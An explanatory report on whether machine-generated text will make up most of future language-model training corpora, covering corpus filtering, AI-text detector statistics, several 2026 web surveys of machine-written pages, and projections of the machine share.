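# Will machine-generated text dominate future training corpora? The evidence, and the consequences for knowledge, publishing and search

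## Training corpora and machine text: the basic terms

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. It learns from a collection of text called a training corpus. For a large current model, the corpus runs to trillions of words, most of them from the public web. Until a few years ago, people wrote nearly all of those words. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and since then people and companies have used language models to write product descriptions, news items, essays and research papers, many of which end up online. Newer models learn from a web that contains this machine text, and their developers generate more of it to use as training material.

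Whether machine text will make up most of future corpora therefore depends on what people put on the web and what developers do with it. Developers have a large influence because they leave out most of the pages a crawler collects.

### From web page to training text

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages and follows their links to other pages. Large developers run their own crawlers, and many also use Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a foundation of the same name has built up through repeated crawls since 2008. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts (roughly, websites). Even a crawl this large can fetch only a limited number of pages, so it has to leave some out. Common Crawl chooses mainly by how central a host is in the web's network of links, but *Host-Aware Web Crawling for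 LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) found that centrality is a poor guide to which pages developers will later want.

A web page is downloaded as code that mixes the article with menus, adverts and scripts, so the next step is to extract the text. Common Crawl offers a plain-text version of each crawl, but it still contains menus and stock phrases. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish language model, therefore extracts the main text from the raw files instead. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) also starts from the raw files, and uses a language model to check each line for leftover adverts and navigation bars.

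Developers then filter the crawled pages and remove duplicates, which eliminates most of the collection. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives a count for each stage. To train Olmo 3, an open model, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls. Simple rules removed pages on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, pages of extreme length, pages full of symbols or internal repetition, and pages not in English, leaving 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies cut the collection by two-thirds, and removing near-copies (the same article under a different header, say) cut it further. After a final step to remove repeated passages, 9.7 billion documents remained, less than 4% of the original number. Part of this drop comes from repeated crawling, since an unchanged page that appears in twenty crawls counts twenty times at the start and once at the end. The order of the steps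 also affects how much each one removes. The pipeline in *CuraWeb* (2026) removes exact copies before it applies a blocklist, so deduplication keeps 22.4% of the documents and the blocklist keeps 94.5% of those.

A classifier, a small program trained on examples to tell "good" pages from "bad", gives each remaining page a quality score. Ostendorff defines quality narrowly, as a page's usefulness for pretraining as predicted by a classifier. This prediction is a proxy for test results, not a measure of how well the page is written.

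Developers also decide how much weight to give each source. They measure text in tokens, the units in which a model reads and writes. A token can be as short as one character or as long as a word, and averages about three-quarters of an English word by the rule of thumb in OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* The Olmo team chose its proportions by training many small trial models on different mixtures of sources and topics. Web text fell from 8.14 trillion tokens in the team's pool to 4.51 trillion in the final mix of 5.93 trillion, while computer code rose from 137 billion to 409 billion because it was repeated about three times. Within the web text, the team repeated the best-scoring pages up to seven times and dropped the worst. Other developers adjust their mix much less. The mix in *OPEN-1B* (2026), about 80% of it web text, gives each source a share in proportion to its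 size on disk and repeats no document.

In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model predicts each next token in this mix, and training adjusts its internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. Building the base model took over 90% of the computing for Olmo 3. Post-training then uses much smaller collections, such as sample answers and pairs of better and worse answers, to shape how the model behaves toward users. Claims about the future of "training data" usually concern pretraining, which uses most of the text.

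### Retrieval, the second route

A page can also influence a model's answers without any training. In retrieval, the system looks up documents while it is answering and adds their text to the model's input, along with the user's question. This does not change the model, which retains none of the text after the conversation ends.

The robots that visit websites reflect this division. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect pages for training and OAI-SearchBot to find pages for ChatGPT's search results, while ChatGPT-User may open a page when a user's question requires it. Site owners can admit one and refuse another in robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a similar set of robots, and on 30 October 2026 it began to recognise a general signal that lets a site refuse AI training without naming specific robots.

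A site that allows search but not training can influence a model's answers without contributing to its training corpus. A new page can appear in an answer as soon as a search system finds it, but a page in a training corpus has no effect until a model trained on it is released. The machine-generated share of a corpus therefore does not measure how much machine text a model retrieves when it answers.

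### What "dominated by machine text" can mean

People who predict that machine text will dominate may have different quantities in mind, such as the stock or the flow of text. The stock is all the text that exists online at a given time, and the flow is the new text that people and machines publish in a given period. Suppose a library holds 900 books, all written by people, and buys 100 more this year, 60 of them written by machines. Machine text is then 60% of the flow and 6% of the stock.

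On the web, newly published text is harder to separate from the existing stock. About a third of the pages in the August 2026 crawl came from addresses that Common Crawl had never visited, but a new address may well hold an article from 2009. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the machine-generated share of everything in a crawl. It distinguishes this from surveys of newly published articles, which can give very different figures for the same month. Training corpora usually resemble the stock more closely than they resemble new text, because developers combine many years of crawls.

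The machine-written share of the web depends just as much on whether one counts sites, pages or tokens. If one site has ten human essays of 3,000 tokens each, and nine other sites each have a single machine-made page of 300 tokens, then machines wrote 90% of the sites, 47% of the pages and 8% of the tokens. The token share is the relevant one for training, because a model learns from every token regardless of how many sites the tokens came from, but surveys of the web mostly count pages.

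"Machine text" covers several kinds of writing. A model may generate a hotel description from only the hotel's name and a list of its rooms, correct the grammar of a letter whose ideas are all the sender's, translate a human reporter's article from English into Turkish, or rephrase a page of mathematics without changing the facts. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, adds mixed cases, such as a writer who takes an outline from a model but writes every sentence alone. Schnell argues that no single boundary separates human from machine text, because who supplied the ideas, who chose the structure and who produced the words are separate questions. Visokay and colleagues count any page that contains text "generated with or revised by" a language model. That definition is reasonable, but it yields a higher figure than a count of fully generated pages would.

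Machine text can enter a corpus by accident or by design. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) documents an accidental case, involving text from a generator far cruder than a modern language model. Some site owners run a tool called Nepenthes, which traps crawlers in an endless maze of pages filled with nonsense text. Common Crawl captured 53 pages of one such maze in 2025. One of them got through the filters into FineWeb, a widely used public corpus, after FineWeb's language check rated it English with a confidence of 0.985. Machine text that is added deliberately is called synthetic data. The Olmo team, for example, had one language model write questions and answers about Wikipedia passages and another rewrite mathematical web pages, because tests on small training runs showed that such material improved the model. Model collapse is the loss of quality or variety over generations of models that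 learn from earlier models' output. Most people who worry about it are thinking of scraped machine text rather than synthetic data, which someone has at least chosen to include.

### The machine share of a corpus

These pieces fit into one formula. Number the sources of a corpus (a web archive, a set of books, a batch of synthetic data) with the index *i*. The machine share *S* of the corpus is then

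$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, a_i\, M_i}{\sum_i w_i\,(a_i M_i + b_i H_i)}$$

Here *M<sub>i</sub>* and *H<sub>i</sub>* are the amounts of machine and human text in source *i*, in tokens, before any filtering. The keep rates *a<sub>i</sub>* and *b<sub>i</sub>* are the fractions of the machine and human text, respectively, that survive filtering and the removal of duplicates. The weight *w<sub>i</sub>* is the average number of times a surviving token from the source is used in training. It is below one if the developer uses only part of the source and above one if the developer repeats it. Where a developer instead fixes a source's share of the mix, as in OPEN-1B, the weight is the number of tokens allotted to the source divided by the number that survived. The numerator is the total machine text used in training, counting repeats, and the denominator is the total for all text.

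If the web were the only source and the filters kept machine and human text at the same rate, the keep rates and the weight would cancel, and the corpus would have the same machine share as the crawl. Web surveys indicate a corpus's machine share only to the extent that these conditions hold. With unequal keep rates, machine text forms the majority of a web-only corpus when *M*/*H* is greater than *b*/*a*. Synthetic data is a source in which *H* is zero, so a developer can raise *S* at will, regardless of what happens on the web. If the developer repeats the best-scoring pages, the sum needs a separate term for each quality band. The calculation also requires assigning text that a model merely edited to either *M* or *H*.

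Filters probably keep machine text and human text at different rates, but the evidence is mixed on which they favour. *Anti-AI in the Wild* found that FineWeb's filters keep only 3.0% of the archived maze pages, but those pages are word salad, which is easy to filter out. Fluent machine text may be kept more often than average. One of the two quality classifiers in *GneissWeb* (2025), IBM's recipe for a web corpus, was trained with synthetic text among its "good" examples, so it could plausibly favour web pages that read the same way. Ostendorff found that roughly half of the variation in quality scores lies between hosts, so whether machine text is kept also depends partly on which sites carry it.

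### How detectors work

Researchers need a detector to estimate *M* and *H*. A detector is a program that predicts, from the text alone, whether a language model wrote it. Some detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and machine text. Others use perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. Models tend to choose probable words, so low perplexity suggests that a model wrote the text. Both kinds of detector compute a score and flag the text if the score passes a threshold.

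A detector's sensitivity is the share of machine texts that it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of human texts that it wrongly flags. Raising the threshold for flagging a text lowers both.

Some error is unavoidable as long as people and models can produce the same text. Schnell states the limit exactly. Let *P<sub>H</sub>(x)* be the probability that a human source produces the text *x*, and *P<sub>M</sub>(x)* the probability that a machine source does. If both sources are equally common, the lowest error rate that any detector can reach is

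$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x \min\{P_H(x),\,P_M(x)\}$$

which is half the overlap between the two. Plain, predictable human prose is at particular risk. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. When the experimenters had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the same essays, the rate fell to 11.6%. Those detectors are old now, and another team got near-perfect results with detectors that it built for one particular kind of exam essay. Error rates belong to a detector together with a kind of text.

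Even a good detector is unreliable for judging a single text. Schnell imagines one with a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. Given 10,000 essays, of which 100 are machine-made, it would flag 95 of the machine-made essays and 495 of the 9,900 human ones. A flagged essay would therefore have only a 16% chance of being machine-made. If half of the essays were machine-made, that chance would be 95%.

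The same 590 flags do much better as evidence about the whole pile. If *q* is the share of texts flagged, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false positive rate, then the true machine share *p* satisfies *q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*), and so

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

With *q* at 5.9%, this gives (5.9 − 5) / (95 − 5), or 1%, which is correct, although nobody can tell which essays make up that 1%. The calculation works without identifying individual mistakes because their number is predictable in a large collection.

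It is predictable only if the assumed error rates are right for the collection being measured, and more data does not help if they are wrong. Assuming a false positive rate of 4% when the true rate is 5% doubles the estimate from about 1% to about 2%. When machine text is common, that mistake hardly matters, and an error in the sensitivity matters more.

Text from before ChatGPT can be used to measure a detector's false positive rate, since almost every flag on it must be false. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) used old university applications and found very low rates for two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero. Counting "mixed" verdicts as machine text raised Pangram's rate sharply. GPTZero's rose about tenfold, but only when the required confidence was lowered as well. Visokay and colleagues did the same kind of test with web crawls from before 2022.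 They had set their main detector to a false positive rate of 1% on standard test texts, but on real web pages it wrongly flagged 4.5% of those in English only and 28.5% of those in English and another language, apparently because site templates triggered it. They therefore correct for false positives separately by language, length and type of site. Sensitivity is harder to measure because nobody has a large set of web pages known to be machine-made. On the available non-English test texts, their detector caught only 36% of those written by machine.

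The equation above cannot correct the results of some detectors. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports a test on collections with a known machine share, in which one off-the-shelf detector flagged nearly every sentence and another flagged few, whatever the true share was. For such detectors, *s* and *f* are almost equal, so the division gives no reliable estimate. A method designed to estimate the machine share of a whole collection, without classifying each sentence, came much closer on the same material.

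## How much of the web is machine-written: surveys with detectors

Five surveys published in 2026 used detectors to estimate how much of the web is machine-written. Their headline figures run from 10% to about 50%. The figures conflict less than this range suggests, because some researchers counted every page in a crawl, some counted only new articles, and others counted whole websites.

### Two estimates for a whole crawl

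Visokay and colleagues sampled 20,000 domains (registered site names, such as example.org) from each of 71 Common Crawl archives between January 2019 and August 2026, then sampled pages from each domain, for a total of 5.1 million pages in all languages. They included only pages from which software could extract at least 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words), a condition that about 58% of pages in the archives met. They scored every page with Open Pangram, a freely available version of the commercial detector Pangram, and also scored the English pages with Binoculars, a detector based on perplexity. After correcting for both detectors' errors, they estimated that 23.6% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had generated or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

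The team's 95% interval runs from 22.9% to 24.4%, but the real uncertainty is larger. A detector may flag more pages than it used to because there is more machine text or because it misclassifies more of the newer human pages. The main analysis assumes that the error rates shifted once, after 2021, and then stayed constant. Under that assumption, fifteen versions of the statistical model gave results between 22.3% and 24.2%. In a small pilot, the team instead let the false positive rate drift gradually. The estimate for the end of the period then ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed, and this version fitted the data about as well as the main one.

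The lowest headline figure comes from the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) took 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl archives. They ran the whole body text of each page through Open Pangram, which scores text from 0 (human) to 1 (machine), and counted pages that scored 0.2 or more. These made up 10% of the pages in July 2026.

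The methodology that the Pew Research Center published with the essay describes a check of 62,370 of these pages with a commercial version of Pangram. The two detectors agreed on 96% of them. This overstates how well they match, since two detectors that label nearly every page human will agree on nearly every page. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.61. The detectors therefore often disagreed about which pages were machine-written, though they gave similar totals.

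### What separates 10% from 24%

The 10% estimate covers only English pages, while the 24% estimate covers all languages. Visokay and colleagues estimated 32.8% for English pages alone, so the gap to explain is between 10% and 33%.

Error correction accounts for only a little of it. Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages flagged, with no correction. Suppose that the detector wrongly flags 1% of human pages and catches 70% of machine pages. With 10% of pages flagged, the earlier formula for the true machine share gives

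$$p = \frac{0.10 - 0.01}{0.70 - 0.01} \approx 0.13$$

or about 13%. These error rates are invented, but they are not far-fetched. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of the pages collected before ChatGPT, and Visokay and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 72% for it on one standard set of English test texts, though with a different cut-off. For correction alone to turn 10% into 33%, the detector would have to catch only 28% of machine pages.

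The choice of pages and text matters more. Bestvater and colleagues set no minimum length and included menus and other text surrounding the article. Visokay and colleagues estimated that their own detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of pages if they counted every English page and didn't extract the main text first. Most of the gap therefore comes from leaving out pages with little text and extracting only the main text from the rest.

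The whole range lies above 10%, so it does not "bracket" that figure as they say, and a gap of 3 to 9 points remains unexplained. The cut-offs may explain part of it. Both teams used the same detector, yet it flagged about 1% of the older pages in one survey and 4.5% of the older English-only pages in the other. If the second team's setting still produced about 3.5 points of extra false positives in 2026, removing them would bring the bottom of its range close to 10%, though neither team tested this.

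The higher estimate uses a more suitable denominator for judging future training corpora. Model developers also extract the main text and discard pages with hardly any, so pages with 500 characters of prose resemble their training data more closely than a random sample of all crawled pages does.

### New articles and new websites

The share is higher among recent pages, as expected, since most web pages predate ChatGPT. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of machine writing in 35% of the July 2026 pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. But only 10% to 15% of pages have a date that software can read, so the 35% is based on at most 1,500 pages, and dated pages may differ from the rest.

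The highest figure is in Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*. Graphite is a marketing agency that helps companies gain traffic from search engines and chatbots, so it has a business interest in the subject. Its researchers selected 55,400 English articles and lists from Common Crawl, each at least 100 words long and dated between January 2020 and March 2026. They ran three commercial detectors (Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero) on them and averaged the results. A year after ChatGPT's release, 35.9% of new articles were primarily machine-written. The share reached 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and has stayed near 50% since. It was 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026.

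The agency's error checks are better than its commercial position would suggest. The detectors each wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT as machine-written. To test how often the detectors missed machine-written text, the researchers had three recent models write 2,000 articles each, and no detector missed more than 4.9% of any model's articles. Applying the correction formula with the average error rates changes the latest figure by less than half a percentage point. The checks did not cover articles that a model drafted and a person then rewrote, and Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* cites such mixed cases as a reason for caution about the result.

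A sample of articles will give a higher figure than a sample of all pages. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, attributes most of the gap between Graphite's 50% and Pew's 10% to this difference, because only Pew's sample includes forums, homepages and category pages, which people seldom use language models to write.

For *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) took monthly samples of new websites from the Internet Archive, a library of saved web pages, between August 2022 and May 2025. They used one page per site, found its oldest saved copy, and ran only the longest paragraph through the detector Pangram, discarding pages where that paragraph had fewer than 100 words. By mid-2025 Pangram classified about 35% of new English-language sites as machine-generated or machine-assisted, up from roughly zero before ChatGPT. The team did not correct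 this figure for detector error. Pew Research Center cites it as consistent with its own 35% for dated pages, but the match is weak evidence for either figure because the two samples are a year apart and contain different kinds of pages.

He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, used a stricter definition and found a lower share. They counted websites whose informational text is mostly machine-generated, and tried to exclude sites where a person writes and a model polishes. They judged whole sites because false positives are as serious a problem here as in Schnell's essay example. If 5% of sites were machine-written and the false positive rate were only 1%, about one in six flagged sites would be human-written, even if the detector caught every machine-written site.

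To reduce such mistakes, the researchers used Binoculars to score 15 pages from each site. Each page needed at least 200 tokens of English prose, most of it not repeated elsewhere on the site. A simple classifier then used the distribution of the 15 scores to flag machine-written sites. In tests, it wrongly flagged about 0.12% of human-written sites from 2014 and missed 1.5% of sites whose main text the team had replaced with machine-generated text. It flagged 7.3% of 117,069 sites from Common Crawl archives between 2020 and July 2026.

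The researchers dated each site by its earliest archived page in their sample. The machine-written share rose from 2.0% for sites dated to the second half of 2022 to 25.0% for the first half of 2025, then fell to 20.9% for January to July 2026. The last figure is based on only 2,839 sites, and the researchers suspect that the fall reflects newer models whose text Binoculars cannot detect.

| Survey | What it counts | Shortest text | Detector | Machine share |
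|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages in a crawl, all languages | 500 characters | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected for error | 23.6% (August 2026) |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages in a crawl | No stated minimum | Open Pangram | 10% (July 2026) |
| Graphite | New English articles | 100 words | Average of Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero | 49.9% (early 2026) |
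| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language sites, one page each | A paragraph of 100 words | Pangram | About 35% (mid-2025) |
| He and Govindan | New English-language sites, 15 pages each | 200 tokens per page | Binoculars | 20.9% (early 2026) |

Graphite found that the machine share of new articles stopped growing in early 2025, just when Visokay and colleagues found that the machine share of the whole crawl began to grow faster. These findings are hard to reconcile, because a constant machine share of new pages cannot by itself make the crawl's share grow faster. If a fixed fraction *r* of pages is new each year, and a constant share *F* of the new pages is machine-written, then the machine share *S* of the whole crawl grows by *r*(*F* − *S*) a year, which slows as *S* approaches *F*. With *r* at 20% and *F* at 50%, for example, *S* would grow by 8 points a year when it is 10%, but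 only about 5 points a year when it is 24%.

Growth also accelerated among English-only pages, from 6.7 to 10.8 points a year, so language does not explain the conflict. Machine text may still be spreading on pages that are not articles, such as product descriptions and the sites of local businesses. Site owners may also be rewriting old pages with language models, which would increase the amount of machine text without adding new articles. Detector error may also account for part of the acceleration, as the pilot with a drifting false positive rate suggests. None of the surveys separates these possibilities, which makes it hard to project the figures forward.

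### Where machine text is concentrated

Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by PageRank, which gives a high score to domains that many other well-linked domains link to. The most central group, about 0.001% of domains, includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union. In August 2026, 11.6% of its pages contained machine text, compared with 27.5% in the least central group. That group makes up 90% of domains and consists largely of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. The difference hardly changes when the team adjusts for language, page length and domain ending. A developer who collected pages only from the most central domains would therefore encounter machine text less than half as often as one who collected them from the least central.

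Both surveys of whole crawls also found large differences by domain ending, in the same order:

| Domain ending | Bestvater and colleagues, English pages flagged in 2026 | Visokay and colleagues, corrected estimate for August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The first column is unreliable for government pages because the detector flagged only about five of the 669 it checked. It also flagged 0.4% of .gov pages in early 2021, long before ChatGPT, so most of the 2026 flags could be mistakes. Errors of this kind are much too small to explain the difference between .com and the two institutional endings.

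English pages contain more machine text than others. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 32.8% for pages in English only, 20.2% for pages in English and another language, and 17.0% for pages with no English. The 17.0% figure is the weakest of their main estimates because only one detector scored the non-English pages, it missed most of the machine text in the available tests, and the result moved between 13.3% and 18.4% with modest changes to the model. English pages still had the higher share in all of these versions.

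Among pages of 300 words or more, 30.2% contained machine text, about twice the share among shorter pages. Training corpora are measured in tokens, and long pages supply more of them, so pages with machine text probably hold more than 24% of the crawl's tokens. Models did not necessarily write all of those tokens, since a page counts even if a model only edited it. Detectors also tend to be weaker on short texts, which could exaggerate the difference between long and short pages.

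Money seems to be a common motive. He and Govindan looked for advertisements, affiliate links and paid services, and found a clear financial incentive on 79.6% of the machine-written sites in their Common Crawl sample, compared with 59.9% of the others. One group of 18 sites shared a single advertising account. Each site covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and attributed all its articles to one invented author with a generated portrait. Together they held over 290,000 posts, more than some newspapers' archives, so counting sites rather than pages makes the operation look negligible.

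Machine-written text is also growing on older sites. The researchers examined 34,172 sites with at least four sampled pages from before ChatGPT's release and at least four from after it. On 14.0% of these sites, the later pages scored clearly more machine-like than the earlier ones. When the researchers shuffled the dates at random, only about 1% of sites showed such a shift. Surveys that cover only new websites will miss this growth.

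Machine-written sites also appear in search results. Between February and August 2025, He and Govindan entered 10,000 titles of how-to articles into Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and collected the top 20 results for each. They had enough text to judge 18,169 of the sites, and classified 13.6% of those as mostly machine-written. At least one such site appeared in the top ten for 43.8% of the queries. Bing ranked these sites only slightly lower than the others, with a median position of 12 compared with 11. General how-to advice is easy to produce, so the result may not hold for other searches.

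### What the detectors miss

The main weakness of these surveys is that language models keep improving while a detector may stay the same. He and Govindan first tested their method in 2025 on sites made with Wix's website builder, and it caught nearly all of them. After Wix rebuilt the tool in September 2026, they generated 67 new sites, and the method caught none. They then made seven sites with each of nine models released in 2026. This was a small test, but the method missed all seven sites from five of the models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Because of these failures, the researchers treat all their figures as lower bounds.

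The same weakness appears on real pages. Visokay and colleagues found that Binoculars flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent English pages that Open Pangram flagged. Some of these pages may contain text that a model merely edited, which Binoculars often misses by design. Whatever the reason, their estimate depends mainly on Open Pangram. They measured its sensitivity on labelled texts from models released in 2025 or earlier, so its performance on text from the newest models is uncertain.

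More accurate detectors are more expensive. In He and Govindan's test, the commercial version of Pangram correctly classified all 660 new Wix pages and all 660 old human pages. Running it on 100,000 sites would have cost over $100,000, while Binoculars cost about $300. Surveys that use commercial detectors, such as those by Graphite and by Dolezal and colleagues, are therefore less exposed to detector error but have smaller samples.

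Stylistic features that language models favour can be counted without a detector. Bestvater and colleagues did this for pages published after ChatGPT's release. Between early 2023 and 2026, em dashes became roughly twice as common, rising from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words. A set of words typical of models, such as "delve" and "tapestry", also became about twice as common, but nearly all of that rise had happened by early 2024. Models' style changes from one version to the next, and people may pick it up, so such counts confirm that writing on the web has changed but don't show what percentage of it is machine-written.

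However accurate their detectors, surveys that use Common Crawl miss text behind a login, inside an app or on a site that blocks its crawler, which includes much of social media. Their length requirements also exclude most single posts, comments and reviews. A long comment thread may qualify, but the whole page gets a single score. If publishers with human writers block crawlers more often than other sites do, the crawled web will look more machine-written than the web that people read. A developer who licenses text from those publishers would then have a corpus with less machine-written text than the surveys suggest.

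### Variety, tone and accuracy

A detector's score does not indicate whether a text is true or useful. Dolezal and colleagues examined this separately by turning six common fears about machine text into measurable quantities and testing whether each correlated with the monthly share of machine-written text.

The researchers confirmed two of the fears. The first was that texts are becoming more alike in meaning. They measured this with a program that converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Average similarity rose with the machine share (a correlation of 0.47) and was 33% higher among machine-written or machine-assisted pages than among human ones. The second fear was that writing is becoming more cheerful. The share of pages with a positive tone also rose with the machine share (a correlation of 0.56), and the average positivity score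 of the machine pages was about double that of the human pages.

These results may partly reflect who uses the models. Machine-written sites are more often commercial, and businesses tend to write cheerful pages about similar services whether or not a model helps them. The study did not compare machine-written and human-written pages on the same subject, which would have separated the effect of the writer from that of the topic.

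The researchers found no support for the other four fears. They saw no significant change in factual errors, uniformity of style, the number of links to outside sources, or padding, which they judged by how far a file-compression program could shrink the text. Yet in a survey for the same study, 83% of US adults agreed that individual writing styles were disappearing online.

A null result from 33 monthly samples is weak evidence, though. With so few samples, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant, and the correlation for uniformity of style was 0.24. The measure of style was also crude, since it compared which three-character sequences appeared in each text. For the accuracy test, a language model picked out up to five factual claims per page, and 50 paid volunteers searched for evidence on them. Only claims they could refute counted as errors. An invented detail about an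 obscure company would usually have been classed as "not enough evidence", so the test could miss the mistakes that are hardest for readers to catch.

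## Whether machine text will become the majority: forecasts

The best-known forecast is far higher than any machine share the surveys found. *Facing reality?* (2022), a report on deepfakes (fake but convincing video, images or audio) by Europol, the European Union's police agency, attributes to "experts" an estimate that as much as 90% of online content might be synthetic by 2026. Europol published the report on 28 April 2022, according to eucrim's *Europol Report Criminal Use of Deepfake Technology*, seven months before ChatGPT's release.

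### Where the 90% came from

The report's footnote for the estimate cites only a popular book, Nina Schick's *Deepfakes* (2020), though a reader could easily attribute the figure to the more than 80 law enforcement experts who took part in the workshops that fed into the report. Reason's *That Time We Tried To Make Sense of a Statistic* traces the figure from the book to Schick's interview with Victor Riparbelli, chief executive of Synthesia, a London company that sells AI-generated video. Riparbelli thought synthetic video might account for up to 90% of all video in as little as three to five years.

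The estimate therefore came from one person with a product to sell, and it concerned video. Europol attributed it to several experts, applied it to all online content and gave 2026 as the date. *The New York Times* then repeated Europol's version, as did Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*, which left out the words "as much as". Neither Europol nor the passage in Schick's book gives a calculation.

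The 2026 surveys estimated that machine text made up 10% to 24% of crawled pages and about half of new English articles, so "up to 90%" was much too high as a forecast about text on the web. The surveys can't refute Riparbelli's own claim, because it was about video and because, as Reason points out, "up to 90%" is compatible with every lower number.

Similar forecasts have since appeared with later dates. *Dream machine* (2026), an essay on the creative economy, repeats a prediction that 90% to 99% of online content will be AI-generated or AI-assisted by 2030. The word "assisted" makes the prediction easier to fulfil. If "assisted" covers every page whose author had a model check the grammar, the prediction could come true while people still wrote most of the words.

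### Two projections from one starting point

A more careful projection can start from the estimates of Visokay and colleagues, who put machine text at about 24% of pages in August 2026, growing by 8.1 percentage points a year. If that growth continues linearly, the share will pass 50% after (50 − 24) / 8.1, or about 3.2 years, in late 2029. If growth keeps accelerating as it has since 2023, it will do so in late 2028. Figures from Bestvater and colleagues imply a much later date. The share of .com pages that their detector flagged rose by 3.9 points in the latest year. If their overall share of 10% grew at that pace, it would reach 50% around 2036.

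A straight line cannot continue forever, since it would pass 100% in early 2036. The replacement model used earlier to compare the surveys is more realistic. In it, new pages with a machine share *F* renew a fraction *r* of the crawl each year, so the crawl's own share *S* grows by *r*(*F* − *S*) a year. Starting from a share *S*<sub>0</sub>, it reaches after *t* years

$$S(t) = F - (F - S_0)\,e^{-rt}$$

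which approaches *F* and never passes it.

If *F* stays at 50%, as in Graphite's sample of new articles, growth of 8.1 points a year requires *r* to be 8.1 / (50 − 24), or about 0.31. The machine share, *S*, then reaches about 40% in late 2029, when the straight line reaches 50%, and just under 49% ten years from the start. If *F* is 35%, the figure Dolezal and colleagues found for new websites, *S* levels off near 35%.

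Other values of *F* are possible. He and Govindan cite a 2025 study of 900,000 pages by Ahrefs, a search-marketing company, which found that 74% of new pages included some AI content. The table shows what each value of *F* implies if *F* stays constant and current growth is 8.1 points a year.

| Machine share of new pages (*F*) | Renewal rate (*r*) this requires | Level that *S* approaches | When *S* passes 50% |
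|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.74 | 35% | Never |
| 50% | 0.31 | 50% | Never |
| 55% | 0.26 | 55% | 2033 |
| 74% | 0.16 | 74% | Early 2031 |
| 100% | 0.11 | 100% | Mid-2030 |

Machine text will become the majority of all existing text only if it makes up more than half of new text, now or later. The main uncertainty is therefore whether its share of new text has really levelled off near 50%.

Independent evidence about *r* gives some reason to doubt the 50% flow. If a fraction *d* of pages disappears each year and the web grows by a fraction *g*, then *r*, the year's new pages as a share of the stock, is *d* + *g*. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, cite estimates that 2% to 16% of links stop working each year, and judge that the web's text grows by 0% to 10% a year. Adding these gives a renewal rate between 0.02 and 0.26, below the 0.31 that a flow of 50% requires.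 The 74% figure requires only 0.16, which is well within the range.

This check is rough. Common Crawl may renew its collection faster than the web renews itself, since about a third of its August 2026 pages came from new addresses. Cheap machine text may also have made the web grow faster than when the team made its estimate, and the model does not account for site owners rewriting old pages.

The inputs also cover different pages. The 24% is for pages in all languages and includes those that a model only edited, while the 50% and the 35% come from English articles and new English-language sites. Comparing only English pages makes the conflict worse. Their machine share was 32.8% and growing by 10.8 points a year. With *F* at 50%, the English part of the crawl would have to renew 63% of its pages each year, and with *F* at 35%, it would have to renew all of them almost five times a year.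 So either the machine share of new English pages, counting edited ones, is now well above 50%, or detector error has inflated the recent growth. Nobody has yet tracked the stock and the flow with the same detector and definition, which would settle the question.

The model can also test the predictions for 2030. If every page added since August 2026 were machine-written and *r* were 0.31, machine text would make up about 80% of the crawl at the end of 2030, short of 90%.

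### What could move the flow

The machine-generated share of new pages can rise because machine output grows or because people publish less. If people kept publishing at the same rate, machine output would have to grow ninefold to raise the share from 50% to 90%.

Cost would not prevent machine text from becoming the majority. Graphite puts the price of a human-written article at hundreds of dollars. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, a model writes 1,000 words for about a cent. But machine text was already very cheap in early 2025, when the machine-written share of new articles stopped growing, so further price cuts alone may change little.

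Automation could matter more, because it removes the remaining human work of setting up a site and posting to it. He and Govindan list six AI website builders, one of which advertises a finished site "in seconds". There is much less evidence about agents (programs in which a model carries out a series of steps on its own) that publish without human review. Briefly's *It's time to push back against the AI internet*, a digest of other outlets' stories, says Inception Point AI has used agents to create more than 5,000 podcast shows. One company's audio output is a weak basis for a forecast about text, though it shows how much a single publisher can produce.

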